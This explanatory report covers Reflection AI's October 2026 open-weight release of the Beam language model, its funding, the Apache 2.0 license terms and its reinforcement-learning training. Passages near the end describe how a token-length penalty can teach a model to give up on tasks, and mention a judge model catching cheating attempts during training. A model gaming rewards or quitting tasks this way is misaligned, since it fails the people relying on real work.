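# Beam's open-weight release under Apache 2.0 and its enterprise launch partners, October 2026

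## Reflection AI, Beam and the release from October 5 to 16

Beam, a large language model, is the first of its own models that the American company Reflection AI has released to the public. Reflection announced it on October 5, 2026 and opened a waitlist for an early version. On October 16, the company published the model's weights for anyone to download under Apache 2.0, a permissive license long used for software. It named more than 40 companies as launch partners, which support the model, host it or build it into their products. Reflection calls Beam a "workhorse" and built it mainly for writing code and for multi-step tasks that it carries out on its own.

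Chinese companies make most of the strongest downloadable models, and many American businesses had already adopted them because they cost less, according to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Reflection had presented itself as the American alternative for a year, during which it raised billions of dollars but released no model.

### Open weights and the other basic terms

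A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, calculates a likely next token, adds that token to the text and starts again. The calculation uses the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers its makers set by training the model on existing text. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, according to Turing Post (2026), an AI newsletter. It handles only text and can take in up to a million tokens at once.

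Beam is a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each token. It uses 23.4 billion parameters per token, called the active parameters, which is a little under 5% of the total. Both numbers matter to a buyer because the computing work for each token grows with the active parameters, while the memory the model occupies grows with the total.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* that Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens from the public web and commercial sources. During reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the training software adjusts it according to a reward for the results. Each complete attempt is called a rollout.

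Inference means running a finished model to get output, and providers usually bill for it by the token. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, because they can write a great many tokens before they finish. Reflection promotes Beam as needing fewer tokens than other models of its size.

The best-known AI companies mostly keep their models' parameters private. Forlini (2026) explains in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind send prompts to the company through an interface, the API, and get responses back. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so users can copy them, run the model on machines they own or rent, and train it further for a particular job.

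A company that uses a model through an API can lose access if the provider becomes unwilling or unable to supply it. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* recalled that Anthropic had closed off its strongest models when the Trump administration threatened to bar foreign nationals from using them. Nobody can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded, but the company has to find and pay for the hardware to run it. Forlini also notes that open models still trail closed ones on performance in many cases.

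Beam is more accurately called "open weights" than "open source", the term much of the press uses. Reflection released the parameters and tools for running and customizing them, but not its complete pretraining data or its training pipeline, as Turing Post points out. An outsider can use and alter Beam but could not rebuild it from scratch.

### From coding agents to open models

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection in March 2024 after leaving Google DeepMind. Laskin is chief executive, and Antonoglou is president and chief technology officer. Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012 as one of its founding engineers and worked on AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and on its successors AlphaZero and MuZero. Both men then worked on Gemini, Google's main family of language models. Antonoglou led the training that follows pretraining, and Laskin led the development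 of reward models, which score a model's answers to guide reinforcement learning.

Reflection AI's team specializes in reinforcement learning, and Beam's training reflects that. The reinforcement learning stage used more chips than pretraining and ran for at least as long.

Reflection AI set out to build coding agents, not an open model, and spent its first year working on them out of public view. When it emerged in March 2025, with $130 million from investors at a reported valuation of about $545 million, it announced a plan to first build a superintelligent system for autonomous coding, then extend the method to other work done on computers. Coding made sense as a place to start because a program either runs or it doesn't, which provides a clear reward. But other companies were already selling coding agents. Anthropic had launched Claude Code, which became one of its main products, a month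 earlier.

Reflection's first product, Asimov, came out in July 2025. It was an agent for understanding a large company's existing code, and it drew on design documents, chat messages and support tickets as well as the code. It ran on other companies' models, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. When Turing Post tried to sign up in March 2026, the page led to a waitlist that nobody could join.

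Reflection turned to open models with its next round of funding, on October 9, 2025, when it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. About $800 million of the funding came from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Particle News. Reflection now said it was building "frontier open intelligence accessible to all". The venture firm Lightspeed had not mentioned openness when it announced its own investment in the company seven months earlier.

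Antonoglou gave Turing Post a technical reason for the change. Reinforcement learning improves an existing model, so a team that wants to do it at the frontier needs a very strong base model. He thought Llama 4, Meta's 2025 open model, was not strong enough, and he saw nothing else in the West that was. Reflection would therefore have to build its own base model, and he reasoned that it might as well be open, because the lack of one was holding everyone else back too.

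The first half of this is convincing, but the second half was already doubtful when he said it. OpenAI had released gpt-oss, a set of open-weight reasoning models, in August 2025, also under Apache 2.0, and Nvidia and the research institute Ai2 had open models of their own. Turing Post also raised a commercial objection, which was that a company selling coding agents can earn money and learn from its customers while its models improve. A company that first builds a base model from scratch earns nothing in the meantime, and it competes where the largest laboratories have the most chips and data. Antonoglou confirmed that Reflection would build models first and applications later.

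Reflection AI says its revenue will come from large enterprises building on its models and from governments that want AI systems under their own control. Its website lists both, along with independent developers, as the groups it works with. In May 2026 the company signed agreements with the US Department of Energy and the Department of War. FutureSearch counts these among a pipeline of memoranda, none of which includes a price.

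### Funding and computing deals

In the spring of 2026, Reflection reportedly raised another $2.5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion. FutureSearch dates the round to March and Turing Post to April, and the exact closing date seems unclear even in funding databases. Laskin confirmed the $25 billion figure on April 23. The company's valuation had roughly tripled in six months, though it had still not released a model. Its staff grew from about 60 people in the fall of 2025 to around 230 by July 2026.

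Much of the money was for computing power. On June 22, 2026, Reflection agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 chips, the kind it used to train Beam, at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center. The rental runs from July 1, 2026 through 2029 and costs $150 million a month after an initial ramp-up. The $6.3 billion reported in headlines is the total of 42 monthly payments at that rate.

Reflection's firm commitment was much smaller, about $900 million or half a year's rent, because either it or SpaceX can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By the time Beam appeared, those three months were over and either company could give notice. A second deal, with the Amsterdam cloud provider Nebius, followed on July 14. It is worth more than $1 billion and also runs through 2029, according to The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026).

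The exit clause looks important given how much money Reflection has. The company has raised about $4.6 billion. Even if it had kept every dollar, the SpaceX rent alone would use that up in about two and a half years, roughly a year before the lease ends. Sales are unlikely to close the gap soon. FutureSearch's median estimate is that Reflection will be taking in $35 million a year by the end of 2027, which would pay for about one week at Colossus 2. The estimate is loose, ranging from $1 million to $350 million, and one large government contract could make it too low. Still, Reflection will probably need new investors or a smaller lease well before 2029, which made releasing a visible model rather urgent.

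### The slipped dates

At the time of the $2 billion round, Reflection planned to release its first model in 2026 and said it had already secured a computing cluster to train it. In January 2026, Antonoglou gave an interview at Davos to the journalist Alex Heath, who reported in *Inside Reflection* (2026) that the company would publish its model "later this year" and hoped it would be the most powerful open-weight model in the world. The earliest target dates, in the first months of 2026, passed without a release.

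In March, Reflection's page on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, held no models or datasets, and the company's blog had two posts. Asked when something would appear, Antonoglou answered, "You will need to wait for it." The newsletter Turing Post concluded that Reflection was too slow and too secretive for a company that preached openness, and that it should release something soon, even if it was imperfect. In July, Antonoglou repeated that the model would come later in the year, but Reflection had not released it by the end of August.

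The wait for hardware may explain at least part of the delay. Deutscher reports that Reflection trained Beam on the SpaceX machines, and those became available only in June. The company apparently did not train Beam on any cluster it had secured in 2025. Once the chips were available, pretraining took less than four weeks and reinforcement learning took four, with a shorter stage in between. Beam missed the early-2026 targets by more than half a year, but Reflection kept the vaguer promise that Antonoglou made at Davos.

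### From the first report to the download

On Sunday, October 4, Axios reported that a launch was close. Reflection published its announcement the next day.

The post was fairly generous with numbers. Reflection gave the model's total and active parameters, the amount of text in its pretraining, the number of chips at each stage, and a table of test scores against rival models. It described Beam as competitive on coding and agent tasks with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it conceded that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, remained more capable overall. Beam's advantage, in Reflection's account, was efficiency. (GLM-5.2 was by then no longer Z.ai's newest model. Forlini notes that GLM-5.3 had replaced it in August.)

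The post did not include the model. Reflection promised to release the weights, documentation and tools for fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data) later in October. It also promised more technical details that month, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Reflection Unveils Open AI Model, Taking on China* (2026), but the full technical report did not come out until November.

In the meantime, a select group of users could try an early version through the waitlist. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* that Reflection was still completing its final evaluations and its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

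There is a decent case for announcing Beam before releasing its weights. A company can correct or withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights once people have copied them, so the final checks should come before the upload. The drawback was that Beam was in practice a closed model for eleven days. Reflection decided who could use it, every published score came from Reflection, and most readers of the announcement couldn't test the model or check the scores.

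The gap also gave Meta, a much larger competitor, time to release a model first. On October 5, Reflection had told Fortune that Beam "advances the frontier for the Western open ecosystem". On October 15, Meta released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. When Beam's weights came out the next morning, Reflection was promoting them mainly on the cost of a finished task, which had been part of its case from the start.

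The October 16 release put the weights on Hugging Face in several versions, some compressed to run on less hardware. It also included code for fine-tuning, ready-made settings for the software that companies use to run such models, and a small helper model that speeds Beam up, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. More training code was to follow within days.

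People without suitable hardware could also use Beam. Reflection opened its own hosted service as a free public beta with daily limits, so people no longer needed the waitlist just to try the model. The company had not yet decided what to charge later. Partners that host Beam, such as the cloud company Baseten, set their own prices.

### How the date compared with a forecast

In August, FutureSearch estimated when Reflection would publish the weights of its flagship open model. Its median date was January 25, 2027. It gave a 10% chance of a release by October 15, 2026, a 25% chance by November 25, and a 10% chance that the weights would still be unpublished on October 25, 2027. Reflection released Beam on October 16, 2026, 101 days before the median date and one day after the 10% date.

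Even a forecaster who is right about the odds will see a result this early about one time in ten, so the miss alone is weak evidence about FutureSearch's methods. Its reasoning is more informative. FutureSearch knew about the pressures toward a quick release: the monthly rent, the high valuation, the commitments to government agencies and the steady output of competitors. It also knew that the White House had just exempted American open-weight models from security reviews before release, which removed one possible cause of delay. It still chose a late date, partly because Reflection had been saying "later this year" since February and partly because the SpaceX chips had only come online in June. It argued that nobody completes a frontier model's pretraining and all the training that follows in a single quarter.

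Reflection did the main training in about two months. Beam is not especially large for a model of late 2026, which presumably helped. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has over 2 trillion parameters, about four times as many as Beam, and Antonoglou puts Beam among the fast, mid-sized models that laboratories release for everyday work.

That leaves some doubt about whether the forecast was about Beam. FutureSearch had also relied on a report in The Information that Reflection planned a first model in 2026 and a larger version in early 2027, and its question concerned the flagship, not a preliminary release. It has since counted Beam as the flagship and closed the question. If a larger model does arrive in early 2027, the August median will look much more accurate.

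## What was published and what the Apache 2.0 license allows

The model Reflection put on Hugging Face on October 16 is version 1.0, according to FutureSearch. The weights make up most of the download, but they can't be used without software that turns text into tokens and runs the calculation. Reflection also supplied that software, along with tools for modifying the model and testing the result.

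| Item | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights in three number formats | Run the model or train it further, in a standard edition or in quantized ones that need less memory and give up some quality |
| Tokenizer | Split text into the same tokens Beam learned from, and turn its output back into text |
| Reference implementation | Read how the parts of the model fit together, and check another program's results against it |
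| Drafter model | Speed up inference by having a small model propose text for Beam to check |
| Serving configurations | Start Beam in a popular serving engine without adapting it by hand |
| Fused kernels | Run several steps of the calculation as one, which saves time |
| Mirror CLI | Use Beam as an agent on a command line, in Reflection's own harness |
| Fine-tuning recipes | Train Beam further on a company's own data, starting from code templates |
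| Evaluation tools | Measure how fine-tuning has changed the model's abilities and safety guardrails |

With a ready-made drafter, companies don't have to train their own or accept slower output. Its guesses help only when Beam would have written the same thing, so it has to match Beam closely. The open-source project *DFlash* publishes a separate drafter for each large model it supports.

The evaluation tools are less noticeable but may matter more. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it worse in other areas. For example, a version trained on insurance forms might get worse at writing code, or stop refusing requests that the original refused. A company that runs the same tests before and after fine-tuning can catch these problems before customers encounter them.

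Deutscher's description of the package does not mention Beam Base, the model as it stood after pretraining. If Reflection held it back, that is a notable gap, because Antonoglou had justified the turn to open models by the lack of a strong Western base model for reinforcement learning. Researchers can still apply reinforcement learning to the finished Beam, but they would be starting from a model that Reflection has already trained to be brief and to behave in certain ways, and they might have to undo some of that training first.

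### Promises and delivery

Reflection released the weights and fine-tuning tools about two weeks before its own end-of-October deadline. It also released items that Deutscher had not promised on October 5, including the drafter and the evaluation tools.

The files Reflection released on October 16 were enough for an engineer to run and modify Beam, but Reflection did not publish the full technical report until November. Before that, companies deciding whether to adopt the model had to rely mainly on Reflection's blog posts to learn how it was made.

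On October 16, Reflection also promised to release recipes for self-distillation "in the coming days". In self-distillation, a model learns from its own output, usually produced under better conditions than it will have later, such as with extra information in the prompt. The method would suit a company that has plenty of documents but few worked examples of the task it wants done. Reflection also promised to contribute some of what it had learned to open-source AI tools, but it gave no date and didn't name the tools, so it will be hard to tell whether it has kept that promise.

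### The terms of Apache 2.0

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software, published version 2.0 of its license in 2004. Corporate lawyers know the license well, so a company that already runs Apache-licensed software can usually approve more of it without a new legal review.

In Section 2, Reflection gives everyone a worldwide, free and permanent copyright license to copy the work, make new works from it, display it, distribute it and sublicense it. The license does not limit the purpose, the number of users or the user's revenue, and it has no list of forbidden uses. A competitor of Reflection may host Beam and charge for it. Other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply.

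The grant is also irrevocable. Reflection can take the files off Hugging Face, but it can't withdraw the permission from people who already have them, and they can pass the files on. The Financial Times reported in October that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it. A new owner would be bound by the license on Beam 1.0 but could choose a different one for the next model. Reflection says it supports developers "through permissive licensing", but this is a statement of policy and doesn't commit it to a license for any future release.

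Under Section 3 of the license, everyone who contributed to the work, including Reflection, licenses the patents that their own contribution would otherwise infringe. Users therefore don't have to worry that Reflection will later demand royalties for a patented method in Beam. The license gives no protection against patents that belong to outsiders.

The patent license ends if the user files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent. This discourages users from suing one another for patent infringement over Beam. Suppose a software company that runs Beam owns a patent on a way of routing tokens between parts of a network, and it sues a cloud provider, claiming that Beam infringes the patent. The company loses its patent license for Beam on the day it files, but it keeps the copyright license. Suing the same provider over an unrelated product would not affect either license.

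Section 4 sets the duties of anyone who redistributes the work, changed or unchanged:

- They must give recipients a copy of the license.
- They must put a prominent notice on any file they changed.
- They must keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices that still apply.
- If the work came with a file named NOTICE, they must pass on the attributions in it.

Under Apache 2.0, anyone who changes the work may add their own copyright line and license their changes, or the whole changed work, under different terms. Copyleft licenses such as the GNU General Public License instead require anyone who distributes a changed program to offer its source code on the same terms.

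Under section 5, anyone who submits a correction to Reflection for inclusion in Beam licenses it on the same terms, unless they state otherwise. Section 6 grants no right to use Reflection's trademarks except to describe where a product came from. A company may write that its product is based on Reflection's Beam, but the license does not allow it to sell the product under Reflection's name.

The last three sections protect the licensor. Reflection provides the work "as is", with no warranty that it works, suits any purpose or avoids infringing anyone's rights (section 7). Reflection accepts no liability for damage unless the law requires it to or it has agreed to in writing (section 8). A redistributor may sell a warranty or support, but only on its own behalf, and it must cover other contributors for any resulting claims (section 9).

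Reflection can't charge for the license, but it can charge for much of what the license leaves out. Its website describes the model as one layer of a larger offer, followed by open-source software for running agents, the physical infrastructure to run that software at scale, and finished solutions. A bank that wants technical support for Beam, for example, will need a contract with Reflection or with a company that hosts the model.

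The license also applies only to people who receive a copy of the work. Developers who send prompts to Reflection's free beta, and customers of Baseten and other hosts, receive answers rather than weights, so their rights depend on the terms of the service. The license on one set of files does not automatically extend to others. Marshall reports Apache 2.0 for the weights, so a company that wants to resell the harness, for example, would need to check the license file that comes with it.

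### Selling a fine-tuned Beam

A company that sells software to insurers might download Beam, fine-tune it on 200,000 past claims to draft decisions, and want to sell the result. Its duties under the license depend on how it delivers the product.

If the company keeps the model on its own servers and lets insurers use it over the internet, it distributes nothing, and the duties in section 4 don't arise. It need not mention Beam at all. It can keep secret the claims data, the training code, the new weights and even the fact that it started from an open model. (A customer's contract or a transparency law might still force it to disclose some of this.)

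Many insurers, however, won't send claims to someone else's server and will want the model on their own machines. The company then has to ship the weights along with the license text, any notices that came with Beam, and a statement that it changed the files. The last requirement is a little odd for a model, because the license dates from a time when changing a file meant editing some lines of code, while fine-tuning can change billions of numbers at once. A sensible way to comply would be to state the change in the documentation and in a label in each weight file.

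The company can still keep the claims data and training code private, and it can release its version under a commercial license that bars insurers from copying or sharing it. Those insurers can download the original Beam for free, so they are paying for the company's changes to it.

The insurance company could instead train an adapter, a small extra set of numbers that adjusts the model's calculations while it runs. Many companies fine-tune this way, leaving the original weights unchanged. The insurance company could ship only the adapter and tell customers to get Beam from Hugging Face, so it would distribute none of Reflection's files. Whether the adapter counts as a derivative work of Beam is debatable, but the company can easily avoid the question by including the license and a line of credit.

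The warranty is likely to be expensive for the seller. If the model wrongly rejects a thousand claims, the insurer will seek compensation from the company that sold it the product, and that company can't recover the money from Reflection. The seller should include this risk in the product's price.

### Whether copyright protects weights at all

Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. A copyright license permits what copyright law would otherwise forbid. If the law doesn't protect a set of weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and a licensor can't use copyright to enforce the license's conditions.

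The case against copyright protection for Beam's weights starts with authorship. American copyright covers original works with a human author. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court denied protection to a telephone directory's white pages because listing names alphabetically involved no creativity, regardless of the effort. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a machine can't be the author of a protected work. An optimization procedure set Beam's 501 billion weights, and no person at Reflection chose any of them. Under *Feist*, the high cost of running that procedure doesn't qualify the weights for protection. American law also excludes methods and systems from copyright, and one can reasonably describe weights as part of a method for calculating the next token.

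However, people made creative decisions that shaped the weights when they selected and filtered the training text, designed the network and decided which behavior to reward. Compiled software is a loose precedent, because copyright protects a program's binary code even though a machine produces it.

The comparison with compiled software seems weak. A compiler translates what a programmer wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in the output. Weights don't preserve the wording of the training code, and they depend at least as much on text that other people wrote. A copyright claim based on the selection of that text is stronger, though it might protect only the selection and not the weights.

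Whether copyright covers the weights matters little to Beam's users, because the license gives them broad permission if it does and they need no copyright license if it doesn't. The patent grant is useful either way, and the accompanying code is ordinary software that copyright plainly protects. The question matters much more for licenses with stricter conditions. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, a company that imposes such conditions could rely on contract law, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who got the files from a third party may not have.

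The license does not cover the rights of people whose writing went into the training data, because Reflection can license only its own rights. Section 7 leaves the risk of infringement with the user. In November 2025, European courts differed on whether models contain copies of their training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of memorized song lyrics. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because its weights did not store them. Beam was trained partly on the public web, so a cautious buyer might ask its supplier for a promise to cover infringement claims.

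### Meta's and Nvidia's terms

Meta published Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, which Marshall says has two conditions that Apache 2.0 lacks. Products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open", and a company that charges others for hosted access to the model must reach a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million.

The second condition mainly affects cloud companies that host models. A manufacturer with billions in revenue could run Muse Spark Open for its own staff without triggering it. But if the insurance software company has $50 million in revenue and sells a fine-tuned Muse Spark Open over the internet, it would have to determine whether it is selling access to the model or a product that contains the model. Beam's Apache 2.0 license doesn't require it to make that distinction.

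Meta previously set a threshold in its Llama licenses, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate license. This affected only a few very large companies. The $20 million threshold is far lower, though it applies to a narrower kind of business.

Meta does not restrict everything it publishes. It released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 on August 10, as Hugging Face (2026) announced. Meta evidently gives away the small model but keeps some control over the large one, which cloud companies could sell at a profit. Reflection has no such cloud revenue to protect yet and needs hosts for its model, so it gives up less by using a permissive license.

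Nvidia also writes its own license terms. A Nemotron model released on April 28, 2026 is licensed under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement (NVIDIA, 2026). Companies can't assume that such an agreement matches Apache 2.0 or Nvidia's previous license. For example, under the 2025 version of Nvidia's Open Model License, users automatically lost their rights if they disabled a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. Apache 2.0 has no such clause, so users may remove Beam's safeguards without breaching the license.

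The choice of license also matters under European Union law, because the AI Act exempts makers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission took the view that a license doesn't qualify if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires separate commercial licenses for particular uses. Apache 2.0 should qualify, but the Muse Model License probably would not.

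Beam may still not qualify for the exemption, which excludes models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 training operations. A standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 for Beam's pretraining, or a third of the threshold. Reinforcement learning also counts, and Reflection used more chips for it, so the total could well exceed the threshold. Even exempt companies must publish a summary of their training content.

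### Open weights and open source

Open source is a higher standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that has approved software licenses since the late 1990s, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under that definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The maker must also provide the parameters, code and information about data that a skilled person would need to modify the system properly.

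Beam meets the definition's requirement for parameters because Reflection published them under a license that the Initiative has approved. It falls short on code, because the definition calls for the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code for processing and filtering data. Deutscher's account of the package mentions no code for pretraining or for filtering data. The fine-tuning recipes don't supply it, since they start from a model that has already been trained.

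The Initiative requires a full description of the training data, a list of the public sources and where to find them, and a list of the data others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee. It does not require the training text itself, a compromise that some free-software advocates criticized as too lenient. A phrase such as "the public web and commercial sources" falls far short of the required detail. A technical report could supply more of it, but Beam would still not meet the definition because of the missing code.

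When the Open Source Initiative tested its definition of open source AI on existing models, Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, did not pass even though its weights, like Beam's, were under Apache 2.0. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, passed, but not because of the license on its weights alone.

Some releases, such as K2 Horizon, go further and include training data and logs as well as weights. Outsiders can check the data for leaked test questions or a company's confidential documents, and researchers can use the logs to see where a training run went wrong and how its engineers responded. Beam's users have to rely on Reflection's own account of these things. Reflection has said, for instance, that it wrote custom filters for each programming language to remove low-quality code, but nobody can rerun the filters from that description or see what they removed.

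Reflection probably couldn't have published all of the data, because sellers of commercial text rarely let buyers give it away. Publishing the web portion would also have made it easier for copyright holders to find their work in it and sue. Reflection more likely withheld the pretraining code because of competition, since a method that trains a model this size in under four weeks is valuable to rivals.

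Few companies could rebuild Beam even with its training data. Pretraining used 6,144 chips for almost four weeks, or roughly four million chip-hours, before any reinforcement learning. The published files and the license cover nearly everything an ordinary business would do to run, adapt and sell a model. The missing data matters more to a government agency or a bank that must establish what a model learned from before using it.

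## How Beam was trained to use fewer tokens

The computation needed for a task depends on how much each token takes and how many tokens the model writes. Reflection set the computation per token when it designed the network, and reduced the number of tokens mainly during reinforcement learning.

### The network

The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the design. Beam has 52 layers, and each token passes through all of them. In 49 of the layers, a router picks 8 of 256 experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, to process the token. The other three layers use all their parameters for every token. Going by the published dimensions, the experts hold about 493 billion of Beam's 501 billion parameters, so only a small share of the model is active for each token.

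A router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn little. Reflection kept adjusting the routing during pretraining to prevent this. By the end, the busiest expert in a layer handled on average only 4% more tokens than an even share.

Every layer also has an attention step, in which the model uses earlier tokens to process the current one. This takes a lot of compute and memory when the model runs as an agent, because its record of commands, files and error messages can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Five of every six layers in Beam can use only the last 512 tokens, while the sixth can use all the earlier text. The attention heads, which run in parallel, share stored data in groups of six, so Beam needs a sixth of the memory that separate copies would take.

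Reflection advertises a context of a million tokens for Beam, but trained it on shorter sequences. Pretraining used sequences of 16,384 tokens, and a later stage raised the length to 32,000 and then 512,000. Reflection bases the million-token claim on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, where the base model still did well at twice its longest training length. This is decent evidence that Beam can find a clause in a very long contract, but weaker evidence that an agent can keep track of a million tokens of its own work, since the final training stage used at most 256,000.

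### Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens

Reflection collected 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and repeated some of the text to reach 23.8 trillion, with code appearing 2.3 times on average. Code made up 35% of the tokens used in training, English web pages another 35%, and science, engineering and math 24%. Web pages in all other languages made up 5%, so a company that wants Beam to answer customers in Portuguese has reason to be cautious.

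The technical share is high partly because Reflection sorted web pages by subject first. It did this because the usual quality filters throw out a lot of good technical writing. Those filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in the math, code and science pages that Reflection kept.

Pretraining ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations for this stage assumes six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. By this estimate, the chips did about 13% of the work they could theoretically have done over the whole run, which is close to the roughly 14% found by multiplying Reflection's measured figures for chip efficiency and productive time.

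A shorter stage called midtraining followed, with 950 billion tokens, 4% as many as pretraining. Nearly half of its main mixture taught coding skills, and much of it was material that other open models had rewritten from real sources. For instance, they turned a calculation in a research paper into a self-contained problem, or a forum thread about a command-line tool into a question with a checked answer. Reflection doesn't name those models in its account of this stage, which may matter to a buyer who chose Beam to avoid Chinese models.

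### Four weeks of reinforcement learning

Reflection trained two expert models from the midtrained model: one to converse helpfully and safely, and the other, the agentic expert, to code, reason and use tools. It used the large reinforcement learning run to train the agentic expert.

Beam's training began with a short round of imitation, in which the model learned the format of answers and tool calls from worked examples. The model then made several attempts at each task. The training software compared each attempt's reward with those of the others and adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely. Reflection had gathered several million tasks and cut them to nearly one million by discarding those that were broken, too easy or too hard.

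The run used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks, or an estimated 7.1 million chip-hours. Pretraining took about 3.2 million chip-hours over 21.9 days, and would have taken at most 4.1 million over a full four weeks. Reflection therefore spent about twice as much chip time on this run as on pretraining.

That doesn't mean it did twice as much computing. About four-fifths of the chips in the reinforcement learning run generated attempts, which leaves much of a chip idle because the text is written one token at a time. The rest updated the model.

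The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives two accounts of the more than 100 million rollouts. In one chapter, Reflection attributes all of them to the four-week run. In another, it counts just over 80 million in twelve production jobs and reaches more than 100 million by including preliminary trials and a later stage that merged the two experts. Both totals are very large for a company that publishes its weights.

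The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour, and about one training step in five included an attempt that had lasted over six hours. Waiting for the slowest attempt each time would have left thousands of chips idle, so Reflection updated the model while attempts were still running. A long attempt could therefore start under one version of the model and finish under a later one. When the training software used a token, the model was on average five versions newer than the one that had generated it.

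### The penalty on tokens

Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam lost nothing by using fewer tokens, and that Reflection simply penalized it for the tokens it used. But he said a model trained this way "naively" will "just learn to not solve the task", since doing nothing takes fewer tokens.

A simple formula shows how this happens. It is an illustration and not Reflection's own:

reward = success − λ × tokens

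Success is 1 if the attempt works and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the penalty per token. If λ is 0.01 per thousand tokens, using 30,000 tokens in a serious attempt to fix a bug incurs a penalty of 0.30, while quitting after 500 tokens incurs a penalty of 0.005.

| Chance that a serious attempt succeeds | Average reward for trying | Reward for quitting | Average reward for trying if only successes pay for tokens |
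|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.20 | −0.005 | 0.07 |
| 29.5% | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.30 | −0.005 | 0.42 |

At a 10% success rate, the model gets more reward by quitting. Each update then makes quitting more likely, so the model tries less often and has fewer successes to learn from. Above a 29.5% success rate, it gets more reward by trying. This threshold falls as the model becomes more concise. If it can fix the bug in 15,000 tokens, the threshold is 14.5%.

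Antonoglou's remedy was a large amount of training, which in his view eventually makes a model both capable and concise. The table shows why this can work, but the amount of training can't be the full explanation. If quitting already earns more reward than continuing, more training will only teach the model to quit faster. The model has to start above the threshold on enough tasks, or the penalty has to start small.

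Another remedy is to apply the length penalty only to successful attempts, as in the last column. Quitting then earns zero, and trying earns more on average if there is any chance of success, as long as the penalty is always smaller than the reward for success. Reflection apparently penalized failed attempts too. When a judge model detected cheating in an attempt, the training software set the attempt's success score to zero but kept the length penalty, which left it with the same reward as an honest failure of the same length.

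This makes the choice of tasks more important than Antonoglou's account suggests. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in length, and the shortest failure gets the best score. Reflection removed tasks on which all or nearly all attempts failed. This would have eliminated many of the groups that train a model to give up, though Reflection doesn't present it as a defense against quitting. The imitation stage probably also helped, because the model could already solve some of the tasks when the penalties began.

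Reflection also gave the model a number for its effort level, which set a token budget for the attempt. If an attempt used up the budget, the software stopped it and gave no credit for success. By varying the number, Reflection trained the model to work within different budgets. Users of the finished Beam can set the effort level themselves.

The exact rule is still a little unclear because Reflection describes it in two ways. Its chapter on reinforcement learning describes a linear penalty on length that favors the shorter of two equally good solutions, while its chapter on test results describes a penalty on unnecessary tokens beyond the budget. Under the second rule, an attempt that finished well within its budget would gain nothing from being shorter.

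Moonshot's Kimi Team found in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) that a similar length penalty could slow learning early in training, so the team trained without one first and added it later. This fits the arithmetic above, because a model that rarely succeeds can gain the most reward by giving up.

Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck of Carnegie Mellon University came closer to Beam's effort setting in *L1* (2025). They put a token budget in the prompt of a small 1.5-billion-parameter model and lowered its reward when it missed the budget. At the same length, the model scored up to 20 percentage points higher on math problems than an earlier method that cut reasoning short or forced it to continue. One version of the training gave wrong answers zero reward whatever their length, which is the remedy in the last column of the table. The answers ran to a few thousand tokens at most, so the result is only weak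 evidence about agents that work for an hour.

Reflection tracked Beam's scores on DeepSWE, a test of original software engineering tasks. Later versions scored higher than the model did after imitation at similar lengths, and matched its scores with fewer tokens. At the highest effort setting Reflection reports, Beam solved 35% of tasks on the first try about four-fifths of the way through the run and 41% at the end.

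Beam got more done with its tokens as training went on, but its answers did not keep getting shorter. Reflection changed the mix of tasks five times, and between changes the median answer length moved by at most a third. In the second half of the run, it moved by less than 5%. Only comparative tests can show whether Beam needs fewer tokens than rival models.

### Sandboxes and cheating

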